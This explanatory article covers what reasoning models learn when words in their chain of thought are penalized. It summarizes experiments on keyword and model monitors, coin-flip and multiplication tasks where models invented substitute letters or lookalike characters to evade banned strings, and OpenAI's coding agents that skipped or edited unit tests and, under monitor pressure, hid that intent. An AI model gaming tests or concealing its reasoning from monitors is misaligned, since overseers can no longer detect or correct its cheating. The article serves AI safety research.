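# What models learn when words in their chain of thought are penalized

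## What is a chain of thought, and why would anyone penalize words in it?

A chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it gives an answer. Reasoning models are large language models trained to do this. A trace can run from a few lines to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of it is in ordinary language, so people can read it, and developers have come to rely on it for signs that a model is about to cheat or deceive someone. Developers may also be tempted to train the model to keep such signs out of its trace, and several research groups have tried this in experiments to find out what a model learns from it.

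### How training shapes the trace

Before reasoning models existed, chatbots would write out their reasoning if the user added a line such as "think step by step". That reasoning was part of an ordinary reply, and the model had been trained to make all its replies look helpful and harmless. For that reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) treats such text as less trustworthy. Reasoning models write their reasoning in a separate place, and a different kind of training shapes it.

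The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes that training in detail. The researchers gave the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero a template that put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a higher score, called the reward. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A simple program checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the attempt followed the template, but did not check the content of the reasoning.

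The training procedure turns each reward into an "advantage", a measure of how well the attempt did compared with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text in the correct attempts more likely and the text in the wrong ones less likely. Because the only reward comes at the end, every token in an attempt can get the same advantage, as *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes.

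So training reinforces the wording of a successful trace as much as the step that solved the problem. Over many attempts, much of this effect cancels out, because training discourages a phrase that is equally common in right and wrong attempts about as much as it reinforces it. But a phrase that is more common in right attempts becomes more frequent. DeepSeek's researchers saw a sudden increase in the word "wait" partway through training, although nobody had specifically rewarded it. Presumably, stopping to recheck a step helped the model reach correct answers. Over the full training run, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

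This kind of training also makes the trace worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes it as a search for traces that help the model reach a high-scoring answer. As long as the reward ignores the trace, the model has no reason to leave out something useful because it looks bad. Korbak and colleagues give another reason, based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and results from the late layers can get back to the early ones only through the tokens the model writes. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to go through the text, which serves as working memory. Some of the reasoning may still stay out of the text, and people may not be able to decode what is there. By default, however, models use words much as people do, because they learned them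 from human writing.

### Reward hacking and the monitors that look for it

A reward depends only on what the scoring rule checks, so a model may satisfy the rule without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an agent (a model that can take actions, here viewing and editing files) that was told to make a partly written program pass all its unit tests. Unit tests are short checks that run a piece of code and compare the result with what it should be. One component, BuildTool, did not exist yet. Instead of writing it, the agent added three lines to a settings file that made the testing software skip every test, so none could fail.

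The agent had written out its plan in plain English in its trace before carrying it out. Other traces from the same company's models contained the phrase "Let's hack". A monitor, an automated system that checks a model's work for misbehavior, can use statements like these.

The simplest design is a keyword monitor, which flags a trace if it contains any string on a fixed list. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) chose keyword monitors for the experiments behind *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, partly because these monitors leave no doubt about whether a trace got past them. The method is crude as a practical safeguard. A list with "hack" and "cheat" on it would have missed the test-skipping plan, which uses neither word. Adding "skip" would catch that plan, but it would also flag harmless traces, such as one in which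 a model decides to skip a blank line in a file.

A model monitor is a second language model that reads the trace and judges whether it shows misbehavior. OpenAI's researchers made one by giving a simple prompt to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. A model monitor can in principle recognize a plan to disable the tests whatever words the agent uses. Having one advanced AI agent watch another in this way is now typical, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The monitor usually sees the agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

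A probe is a classifier, usually a linear one, that uses a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) rather than its written output to estimate whether some property is present. *Undercurrent* (2026) lists honesty and power-seeking among the concepts that researchers have detected with probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their work informed the use of probes against misuse in the public versions of Google's Gemini. They first had to design new probes because existing ones worked poorly on long inputs. Probes are still less established than chain-of-thought monitoring. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, a report based on interviews with 25 experts, calls the chain of thought the most informative monitoring signal at present and describes methods based on a model's internals as a promising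 backstop.

Recall and precision measure how well these monitors work. Recall is the share of misbehaving traces that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged traces in which the model misbehaved. If 50 traces in 1,000 contain a reward hack, and a monitor flags 60 traces of which 40 are hacks, its recall is 80% and its precision is about 67%. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after a trace is flagged. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when the model can easily try again.

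### Reading the trace and grading it

A developer can do two quite different things with a monitor's verdict. One is to act on it from outside: block the action, have a person look at the case, or repair the task. When OpenAI's monitor brought to light two hacks that had spread through nearly all of a model's training tasks, the staff patched the bugs that made them possible. The trace affected what people did, and the reward still ignored it. (Korbak and colleagues suspect that even this could, over many training runs, favor models whose traces give less away, but the pressure is indirect.)

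The other is to put the verdict into the reward. Skaf and colleagues write the general form as

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - p_{\text{CoT}}$$

where the first term is the reward for the task and the second a penalty for what the monitor finds in the trace. Now the monitor's mistakes matter in a new way. A false alarm punishes honest work, and a miss pays the model for having got past the monitor. Suppose that a successful hack earns 1, that a forbidden word costs 0.5, and that an honest attempt succeeds a third of the time. Hacking in forbidden words earns 0.5. Honest work earns 0.33 on average. Hacking in words that are not on the list earns the full 1, and if the model ever stumbles on that combination, training will reinforce it. A heavier penalty would make honest work better than open hacking, but it would not touch the third option.

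In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi argues that developers should train on a model's output and never on its trace, because the trace is how they find out that the model is misbehaving. OpenAI takes a softer position, recommending against "strong" optimization pressure on the trace, meaning a reward that depends heavily on what the trace contains, and urging extreme caution with even light pressure.

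### Why developers are tempted

One motive is appearance, since a trace that users can see is part of the product and may contain material that the company's content policy forbids in answers. For this reason, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells programmers who build on the company's open models not to show raw traces to users, and recommends a summary instead. A company that did want to show them would have to accept that customers will occasionally see lines like "Let's hack", or train the model not to write them. Skaf and colleagues expect regulation, as well as customers, to push companies toward removing such text.

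In its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers not to train traces to "look nice", other things being equal. It also declines to recommend publishing traces, because publication would create pressure to sanitize them. Korbak and colleagues saw the same danger but made no recommendation either way.

People also penalize words in the hope of removing the behavior itself. This is plausible because the trace is part of how the model gets to its answer, so a model that never writes down a plan to skip the tests might never carry one out. Searching text for a list of strings also takes almost no effort, whereas finding and closing every loophole in thousands of training tasks is slow work. And the results can look good at first. When OpenAI penalized coding agents for traces that its monitor flagged, the agents cheated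 less, although the monitor could no longer detect most of the cheating that remained.

DeepSeek-R1, a widely known model, has already been trained with rewards that depend on the trace. Its predecessor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. For R1, the researchers added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the trace that belonged to the target language, and accepted slightly worse performance in exchange for readability. They also had a safety model score the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmful content, but they scored helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. The language reward grades only vocabulary, and its purpose was harmless, even helpful to anyone who wants to read the trace. A penalty on alarming words is different because those words are evidence of something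 the developer needs to know about.

Penalizing a word may remove it from the chain of thought without removing the intent behind it. A keyword monitor can't distinguish an agent that has stopped skipping tests from one that still skips them without writing "skip", so it penalizes neither. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Here, alarming words in the trace are the measure of intent, and the penalty makes their absence a target. An experimenter can find out whether the law applies in a given case only by measuring the agent's behavior separately from the trace.

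### A useful and fragile opportunity

Korbak and colleagues brought these concerns together in a position paper in July 2025. Its 41 authors include researchers at the competing companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and at the UK AI Security Institute. The paper is about monitorability, which OpenAI defines as how well a monitor can predict what a developer wants to know about a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated.

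The case for optimism depends on a distinction between necessity and propensity. On hard tasks, a model may be unable to succeed without writing its reasoning down. If the most dangerous actions require this, a monitor has a good chance of detecting them in advance. On easier tasks, the model may write its reasoning down merely because it tends to. A monitor can still catch things there, but a clean trace is weak evidence of safety, since the model could have done the same reasoning without writing it down. The paper does not establish how much of the success of monitoring so far is due to each.

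They call monitorability fragile because it depends on how developers currently train models. One threat they name is direct supervision of the trace, which includes rewards for brevity or style as well as penalties for offensive content. Others are heavier reinforcement learning, indirect pressure from rewards on the final answer, and new architectures that let a model reason at length without writing anything. They do not ask for a ban on supervising traces. Such supervision might make models reason more safely, and a developer might be right to use it if it greatly improved behavior and reduced monitorability only slightly. They wrote that it was not well understood how much pressure a trace can take before it stops being informative.

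Evidence that monitorability is fragile has since grown. In December 2025 OpenAI still found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models (quoted in Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the UK institute's pre-release tests that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than expected (2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

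A chain of thought can become less informative about a model's reasoning even if no words are penalized. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better base models and some architecture changes to a greater ability to reason without writing the reasoning out, and links reinforcement learning and model-written training data to greater control over what the chain of thought contains. Because so many factors can affect a released model, it is hard to isolate the effect of a word penalty there. Clearer evidence comes from small experiments in which researchers choose the forbidden words and can check what the model does instead.

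## What does a model do when specific words are banned from its reasoning?

When a penalized word disappears from a chain of thought, the model may have dropped the reasoning that contained it, continued that reasoning silently, or written it in other words. Skaf and colleagues designed two small experiments to test whether a model would learn to reword its reasoning. Their paper appeared in June 2025, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted it later that year. McCarthy, Georgiev and colleagues (2025) had described the same experiments in April in a blog post, *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, which also covers the runs that failed.

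Both experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. It has about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes it far smaller than the models that companies sell. The researchers chose tasks that the model needed written steps to solve, so it could not easily switch to reasoning silently. They then penalized strings of characters that the model used to reach its answer. The prompt did not suggest using a code. The only incentive to change the wording was a keyword monitor that lowered the reward for each banned string it found.

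### Multiplication without the multiplication sign

In the first task, the model multiplied numbers by splitting the problem into easier parts. For example, to find 23 × 47, it might write "23 * 40 = 920" and "23 * 7 = 161", then add the results to get 1,081. Each multiplication line contains a symbol or word for "multiplied by".

In one run, McCarthy and colleagues banned only the asterisk, and the model wrote "times" instead. In the next, they banned seven strings: the asterisk, "x", "mult", "times", "and", "by" and "prod". The model wrote "\cdot", the command for a raised multiplication dot in the typesetting system LaTeX. They then asked ChatGPT for synonyms and banned about 70 strings. This time the model used "∗", a mathematical character that looks almost the same as the keyboard asterisk but has a different numerical code, so the monitor did not match it. The researchers did more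 runs and describe these three as representative.

Something similar happened in a quick test with logic puzzles about invented creatures. After "tumpus" and its plural were banned, the model wrote "tumpsus" and kept reasoning about the same creature.

These traces are still easy to understand, and they still contain the steps of the calculation. The model didn't need to invent anything, because its training text already contained many ways to write a multiplication sign and, no doubt, many spelling mistakes. Banning the most likely form left the others available.

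The seven-string list also penalized harmless text, since "and" and "by" appear in all sorts of sentences that have nothing to do with multiplication.

### A code for heads and tails

In the second task, the model had to track which side of a coin was up through a series of flips and report the final side. With no words banned, it wrote a line for each flip stating which side was up. The researchers banned "Heads", "Tails", "H" and "T" from this reasoning.

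In several runs, the model ended up writing "S" for heads and "D" for tails. In one run it used "P" and "D", and in another "R" and "L". In yet another, it used characters that look like "H" and "T" but were not on the banned list, much as it had with the asterisk. Except for these lookalikes, the new strings have no obvious connection in meaning or shape to the old ones. Skaf and colleagues call this steganography (hiding a message inside innocent-looking text), though that term is open to dispute.

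The letters may be less arbitrary than they look. A reader of the blog post suggested that "S" and "D" stand for "same" and "different", and that the same model, used as a monitor, might have understood them. This is plausible, because if each letter compared the coin with its starting side, the pair would record everything the model needed. A similar explanation for "P" and "D" is harder to find.

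The penalty list had only four strings, so the model could still have used ordinary synonyms such as "face up". One likely reason it turned to other letters instead is that it had already shortened its traces to something like "Flip 1: H" by the time the researchers penalized "H" and "T". Replacing one letter with another is a smaller change than switching to a new phrase.

### How the reward worked

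Skaf and colleagues combined several terms in the reward for the coin-flip task:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \left(1 - e^{-kn}\right) - s$$

The task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. The number *n* is a weighted count of the banned strings in the trace, and *k*, set to 0.075, controls how quickly the penalty grows. The last term, *s*, is 2 if the response is very short and 0 otherwise.

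The 0.1 encourages the model to keep its answers in a form the scoring program can read, even when they are wrong. The deduction for short responses is there because the easiest way to avoid banned words is to write almost nothing. A model that did this would stop reasoning, and the experiment would show nothing about substitutes.

The penalty for banned strings can never exceed 1, however many the trace contains, so it can't overwhelm the reward for a correct answer. It rises steeply with the first few banned strings and then flattens. Removing one string from a trace with 40 raises the reward by only about 0.004, while removing the last remaining one raises it by about 0.07. McCarthy and colleagues chose this shape so that a model that has nearly eliminated the banned strings would still gain noticeably from removing the rest.

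Suppose an ordinary trace contains ten banned strings at full weight, a number chosen only for illustration, and the model reasons correctly 98% of the time, the accuracy the researchers measured after training. The average task reward is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.98, and the penalty is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 0.53. If the model instead filled the space with empty text and guessed on a task with two possible answers, its average task reward would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

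| What the model writes | Accuracy | Penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning with ten banned strings | 98% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Empty filler, then a guess | 50% | 0 | 0.55 |
| Correct reasoning in substitute words | 98% | 0 | 0.98 |

Substitution earns by far the most reward. But guessing earns more than open reasoning, so a model that has not yet found a substitute can get stuck guessing. With these numbers, open reasoning earns more than guessing only when there are fewer than about seven and a half banned strings. Above that, training favors a model that stops reasoning and pads its response.

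Early in training the model was well above that level. It was wordy, and McCarthy and colleagues noticed that it often used "h" and "t". The monitor ignored capitalization. If it also counted letters inside longer words, as their remark suggests, "Then the coin turns over" would contain five banned strings without mentioning either side of the coin. At 40 full-weight strings, accurate reasoning would earn an average of 0.03.

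So they introduced the penalties gradually. According to their blog post, the model learned the task without penalties for the first 10 training steps (each step is one batch of attempts and the update that follows). Then they penalized "Heads" and "Tails", which encouraged shorter traces. After step 20, they also penalized "H" and "T", at 0.9 times the weight used for the full words. The lower weight made abbreviating slightly better than writing the full words, and they thought the model might find a code more easily if it was already abbreviating.

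The researchers made these choices so that a substitute would be more likely to appear, because they wanted to know whether a model could learn one at all when training rewarded it. These runs can't show how often a model would learn a substitute under a word penalty that nobody had tuned to produce one.

### Whether the model used the new letters

The letters in a trace full of "S" and "D" might play no part in the model's reasoning. The model may have learned to track the coin without writing anything down, and may write letters only because training left it with a tendency to write something. To check, the researchers prefilled one trained model's reasoning, meaning they wrote the beginning and let the model continue. This model used three letters, where "R" seemed to mean heads, "L" tails, and "S" that the coin was on the same side as before.

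They tested each version on 320 samples. The model was right 98% of the time both with no prefill and when they prefilled "Flip 1:" and left the letter to the model, so prefilling did no harm in itself. When they wrote "R" after the colon in every problem, accuracy fell to 56%. With "L" it fell to 55%. The blog post also gives a figure of 50% for "S".

At first sight it may seem that a model relying on a false first step should get everything wrong. But the researchers forced the same letter into every problem, whatever the coin had done. With only two sides, a fixed letter is right by luck in about half of the problems. In those the model continues from a true statement and nearly always gets the answer. In the other half it starts with the wrong side, and each later flip turns a wrong side into another wrong side, so the final answer is nearly always wrong as well. The expected accuracy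 is

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 2% = 50%

If the model's answers hadn't depended on its letters, its accuracy would have stayed near 98%. If it had guessed whenever the letter was wrong, it would have scored about 74%, since it would still have done well on the half of the problems where the letter was right. The results are much closer to 50% than to either figure. With 320 samples the standard error is almost 3 percentage points, so the scores of 55% and 56% could be chance variation around 50%, or the model may occasionally have recovered from a wrong letter.

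The 50% accuracy could also mean that any forced letter, right or wrong, disrupted the model so badly that it guessed every time. Splitting the problems by whether the forced letter happened to be right would settle this. If the model was using the code, accuracy should be near 98% when the letter was right and near 2% when it was wrong. McCarthy and colleagues looked through some of the traces by eye and thought that the model carried on as if the forced letter were correct. That favors the simpler explanation that the model relied on the letters, and the evidence for it is fairly good, at least for this one model.

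The claim about word penalties depends on whether the letters served the same function in the model's reasoning as "Heads" and "Tails" had. If they did, the penalty changed the model's vocabulary but not its method, as Skaf and colleagues conclude.

### Why many runs found no substitute

Many of the coin-flip runs never evaded the monitor. When the researchers repeated their final settings with three different seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run), only one run learned to answer correctly while avoiding the penalty. This shows that substitution can happen, but three runs are too few to estimate how often, since one success in three is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 90%.

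McCarthy and colleagues were surprised by how hard it was to get the model to change its wording. Rewards could stay flat for a long time while the model wrote "Flip 1: H, Flip 2: T", although changing a single "H" to almost any other letter would have earned a higher reward. They attribute this to exploration, the process by which a model comes across new behavior during training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model has already tried, and after learning the task, the model wrote almost the same thing every time, so it rarely tried another letter, such as "S".

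The reward may also have done little to encourage the first step toward a code. Suppose a trace lists ten flips as "H" or "T", each counted at 0.9. Replacing one letter raises the reward by about 0.036, but that gain disappears if the odd letter makes the model lose track of the coin and lowers its accuracy by more than about 4 percentage points. A model with a consistent code loses no accuracy, but to develop one it has to start from a trace that mixes one unfamiliar letter with nine familiar ones.

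Several observations support the exploration account. When the researchers suggested a code in the prompt, such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, the model learned quickly and consistently. When they mixed ready-made solutions into the training batches, adding more solutions made it learn faster. In the successful runs, the reward often stayed level and then jumped, as one would expect if the model learned the trick soon after finding it by chance.

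They had already tried to encourage variety by raising the training weight on entropy (a measure of how varied the model's choices are) from 0.001 to 0.02, and by starting from a version of the model that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. They did not test which of these changes made a difference. A quick trial with a version of the model more than twice as large gave similar results.

Other experiments with small models suggest that codes are hard to discover. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a model half the size never found a way of reasoning that was both unreadable and useful, even after roughly a billion tokens of training. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for misleading a language model that read its traces. The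 Qwen model mostly left steps out, and its attempts at encoding were unreliable and inconsistent.

The model had trouble finding a substitute but little trouble using one. Finding one may be easier in a large company's training run, which includes far more attempts than these experiments did, and for a larger model, which may already know more about codes and euphemisms. One reader of the blog post suggested keeping such write-ups out of future training data, since a model that has read about a code may not need to discover it. Exploration was much less of an obstacle in the multiplication task, where the model kept finding substitutes that it already knew. Most alarming words in a real trace are more like "times" than like "S", because there are many ordinary ways to say that one is going to skip a test.

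### Telling a model to avoid a word

A developer could also tell a model not to use a word, but this rarely worked in experiments published in 2026. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that 13 models followed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

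This is consistent with the coin-flip result, because an instruction requires the model to control its wording immediately, whereas a penalty in the reward changes the model over many attempts. OpenAI found that one open model became more than ten times worse at following such instructions during reinforcement learning on mathematics. This decline may be related to the exploration problem if training on a task makes the wording of the reasoning more rigid, but nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

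A little training may reduce this rigidity. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), working with the evaluation group METR, trained four open models, each on 240 examples of reasoning that obeyed an instruction, such as to use capital letters, omit commas or stay within a word limit. On a different set of instructions, average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, and avoiding given words was among the skills that improved most. Nishimura-Gasparian suggests that so little training probably brought out an ability the models already had. The tests allowed synonyms for the banned words. In one example, a model solved a problem about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle without using the word "uncertainty" by never naming the principle.

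Newer models are also better at this. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model has more control over its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The low figures from early 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what the latest models can do.

### Harmless words as stand-ins for bad intent

The researchers used the asterisk and "Heads" as stand-ins for signs of bad intent because they could easily check whether the model still did the reasoning. The experiments therefore show what happens in general when a model is penalized for words its reasoning depends on. Applying the results to plans to cheat or deceive requires a further inference.

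One difference is whether the model has another way to earn a high reward. In the coin-flip task, it could earn one only by tracking the coin, so it had to keep that reasoning in some form. Guessing earned little more than half as much as successfully encoding the coin's state. By contrast, a model that plans to skip its unit tests can drop the plan and write the missing code. If it is good enough at the honest task, a penalty on open cheating may push it toward honest work before it tries hiding the cheating behind different wording.

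Another difference is whether the bad behavior needs written reasoning. McCarthy and colleagues had in mind a cheat so complicated that a model would have to plan it in its trace, and they say the coding hacks in OpenAI's experiments do not seem to require this. For a simple hack, a model under a word penalty could leave out the plan, so it would not need substitutes for the banned words.

Developers do penalize harmless words. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty that reduced the reward for correct responses containing words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". It was meant to stop the model from thinking aloud in answers that were supposed to be direct, and it did not apply to mathematics and reasoning tasks in the model's thinking mode. In samples of mathematics answers from near the end of training, responses averaged 7.3 such words without the penalty and 0.6 with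 it, or 0.75 and 0.21 per thousand characters. The responses must therefore have been much shorter with the penalty, at roughly 2,900 characters instead of 9,700, which accounts for a good part of the drop. A count of listed words can't show whether the model rechecked its work less often or used other words to do so.

Another limit of the coin-flip and multiplication experiments is that the monitor could only match strings. McCarthy and colleagues wanted to see the same kind of training with a language model as the monitor, preferably on tasks where a model has a realistic opportunity to cheat and needs its chain of thought to do so.

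## What happens when a language model, not a word list, judges the reasoning?

OpenAI published an experiment of roughly this kind in March 2025, a month before McCarthy and colleagues' blog post. A language model judged the reasoning of an agent that had an easy opportunity to cheat, although cheating did not take much thought. Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, and OpenAI's post on detecting misbehavior summarizes it. Later studies of penalties on the chain of thought usually start from this paper. Its models date from the time of o1 and o3-mini, two of OpenAI's earliest reasoning models, so its figures are a poor guide to how today's models behave.

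### Monitoring without a penalty

Baker and colleagues first observed a leading reasoning model whose trace had no effect on its reward. The model was still training on coding tasks with unit tests, and it found many ways to avoid the work. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a case in which the tests checked only for a report of success, so the model wrote "return true" instead of the required function. In another case, it replaced pandas, a widely used data analysis library, with an empty imitation. thezvi relays an example in which the model wrote a program to search the project for the test file and look up the expected answer.

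Two hacks spread through nearly all of the training tasks. One called exit(0), which ends a program and reports success, before any test could fail. The other raised SkipTest, which makes the testing software skip a test. A GPT-4o monitor caught 95% of these hacks when it saw the agent's trace as well as its actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions.

The blogger thezvi wondered why the action monitor hadn't done better on hacks this blatant. A likely reason is that both commands have legitimate uses. Programs often end with exit(0), and programmers skip tests that depend on something not yet installed. The code can look much the same whether the use is legitimate or a cheat, while a written plan to get around the tests makes the purpose clear.

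The 95% figure covers only two hacks, both of which the researchers knew about. A hack that left no sign in the trace or the actions would not have entered the calculation. Later and wider tests still support the general finding. In December 2025 evaluations across 24 environments, OpenAI found that monitoring the trace was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and outputs in almost every setting. How much the trace adds depends on the hacks. According to *A False Average* (2026), about 77% of the hacks in the Terminal Wrench dataset are recognizable from the actions, and a monitor needs the reasoning to recognize the other 23% or so.

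Models do not always reveal their hacks this readily, even when nobody penalizes the trace. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned the reward. Across three tasks, the trained models acted against their instructions 87% of the time on average, but a monitor reading their traces flagged only 18% of those cases. In the word-limit task, some answers ran to three times the limit after a trace that was mostly about staying within it.

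Other training settings may also affect whether a trace is informative. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which a model learned to hack after they had asked it not to. The trace matched what the model did in one run but not in the other, which included a penalty for drifting away from the original model's behavior. That is only one run of each kind, but together with Yan and Hewitt's result it means that an uninformative trace doesn't prove that someone penalized it. To show that penalizing the trace caused the concealment, an experiment needs a comparison agent trained on the same tasks without that penalty.

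### A task designed to make cheating easy to count

Baker and colleagues included such a comparison in their training experiment, which used a less advanced agent than the one they had monitored. They gave it coding tasks in which it could edit the tests, and told it not to. Researchers call this kind of setup a honeypot because it gives the agent an obvious chance to cheat and lets them record whether it does.

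Because the agent could edit the tests, the researchers could also measure cheating without relying on the monitor. After each attempt, they could restore the original tests and run them. The agent had solved the task if its code passed the original tests too, and had cheated if its code passed only with the edited ones.

The baseline agent earned its reward for passing the tests, edited or not. The other agent had to pass them without triggering a language model that read its trace:

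reward = 1 if the tests pass and the monitor does not flag the trace; otherwise 0

Under this rule, a cheat that the monitor catches gets a reward of 0, the same as an honest attempt that fails. Suppose that editing the tests always makes them pass and that the monitor never flags honest work. The average reward for an honest attempt is then the agent's chance of solving the task, and the average reward for a cheat is the chance that the monitor misses it. If the monitor misses 10% of cheats, cheating earns twice as much as honest work on a task the agent can solve 5% of the time, but only a fifth as much on a task it can solve half the time. So the rule discourages cheating on tasks the agent can often solve, but does little to discourage it on tasks the agent can rarely solve.

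A penalty for getting caught would change the first of these cases. If a flagged attempt earned −1 instead of 0, cheating with a 10% chance of escape would be worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, far below honest work. The agent might then give up cheating before it found a way to hide it. But the penalty would do little to deter an agent that had already learned to avoid detection, since cheating with a 98% chance of escape would still be worth 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. The experiment did not include such a penalty, so it can't show whether one would have prevented the outcome.

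### Less cheating, nearly all of it undetected

The agent trained against the monitor cheated less than the baseline agent and solved more tasks honestly, a benefit that summaries of the paper often leave out. This result fits the reward rule, which gave open cheating no reward and left honest work as the obvious alternative on tasks the agent could do.

But the agent still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. The baseline agent cheated more, but a monitor could detect much of it. thezvi also points out that, late in training, both agents got worse at solving tasks without cheating. As long as cheating goes unpunished, it earns reward more reliably than solving the task honestly, so more training tends to produce more cheating.

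This was obfuscated reward hacking, because the agent kept earning rewards in an unintended way but its trace no longer revealed it. The monitor was a language model that understood the text, so the traces had to look innocent to it. The agent could not have avoided detection just by using a synonym for "hack" that a word list would miss.

OpenAI published one of these altered traces, which reads like an attempt to find a bug. The agent first wrote that part of the code had no problems, then considered how a counter called "succession" got its value and which function might be increasing it by mistake. It identified a likely error and suggested a fix. Only the last line mentioned another possibility, "or test adapted to behavior". The agent then opened the test file and replaced the line that checked the counter with a command that does nothing, adding a comment about "adjusting expectation".

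The baseline agent's published trace, by contrast, is the one about the missing BuildTool, in which the agent openly plans to skip every test. Both agents disabled a check instead of fixing the code. The penalized agent's trace hints at this only briefly and vaguely, after a much longer discussion of a real fix. A search for words such as "skip", "hack" and "cheat" would find nothing in the penalized agent's trace.

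OpenAI describes the trace as hiding the agent's intent. But the agent may really have been looking for the bug and switched to editing the test at the end, with little or no reasoning in between. The researchers also chose this example for publication, so we can't tell from it how often traces contained a hint like "test adapted to behavior".

### Rejecting flagged attempts instead of penalizing them

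A developer can also use a monitor to filter the agent's work after training. The agent trains with no penalty on its trace. Once the agent is in use, the monitor reads each attempt, and if it flags one, the agent tries again. Baker and colleagues tested this method, called rejection sampling, with up to 32 tries per task, and compared it with including the monitor's judgment in the training reward.

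Early in training, putting the monitor in the reward made the agent more capable than the baseline without making it hack more often. Later, the agent learned to fool the monitor, and the approach lost that advantage. Rejection sampling avoids this problem because it never rewards the agent for fooling the monitor, but it did not help much after long training either.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the monitor flags 95% of cheats and no honest attempts, the agent makes up to 32 attempts, and the developer accepts the first one the monitor does not flag. The result then depends on how often the agent still attempts the work honestly.

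| Share of attempts that are honest | Share of accepted attempts that are honest | Tasks with all 32 attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | almost none |
| 5% | 51% | 4% |
| 1% | 17% | 14% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a filter can only select from the honest work an agent already produces. As training makes the baseline agent cheat more, a growing share of the attempts that get through are cheats the monitor missed, even though the monitor is as accurate as before. Rejection sampling also takes more compute, because each retry is another full run of the agent.

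Training against the monitor has an early advantage because it can change what the agent attempts. Rejection sampling may work better with a moderate amount of training and enough retries, but the best amount of training probably differs between tasks, so a developer would have to guess it in advance or measure it.

### Was the concealment too easy?

McCarthy and colleagues remark that OpenAI's coding hacks do not seem to require a written plan, and this applies especially to editing a test. An agent that edits a test without planning has nothing to conceal in its trace. On this view, the experiment shows that an agent can stop mentioning something it never needed to write down, which is much less worrying than hiding a complicated plan.

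Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, give a hypothetical example that helps separate these cases. If the task and the hack are both simple, as when a model hard-codes the answers that the tests expect, the model needs no trace. On a harder task, it may need its trace to understand the problem and find that it can't solve it, but it can then hard-code the answers without further writing. Only a complicated hack forces the model to reason at length about the hack in its trace. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work in that last case, except in models trained under direct pressure on the trace, citing Baker and colleagues.

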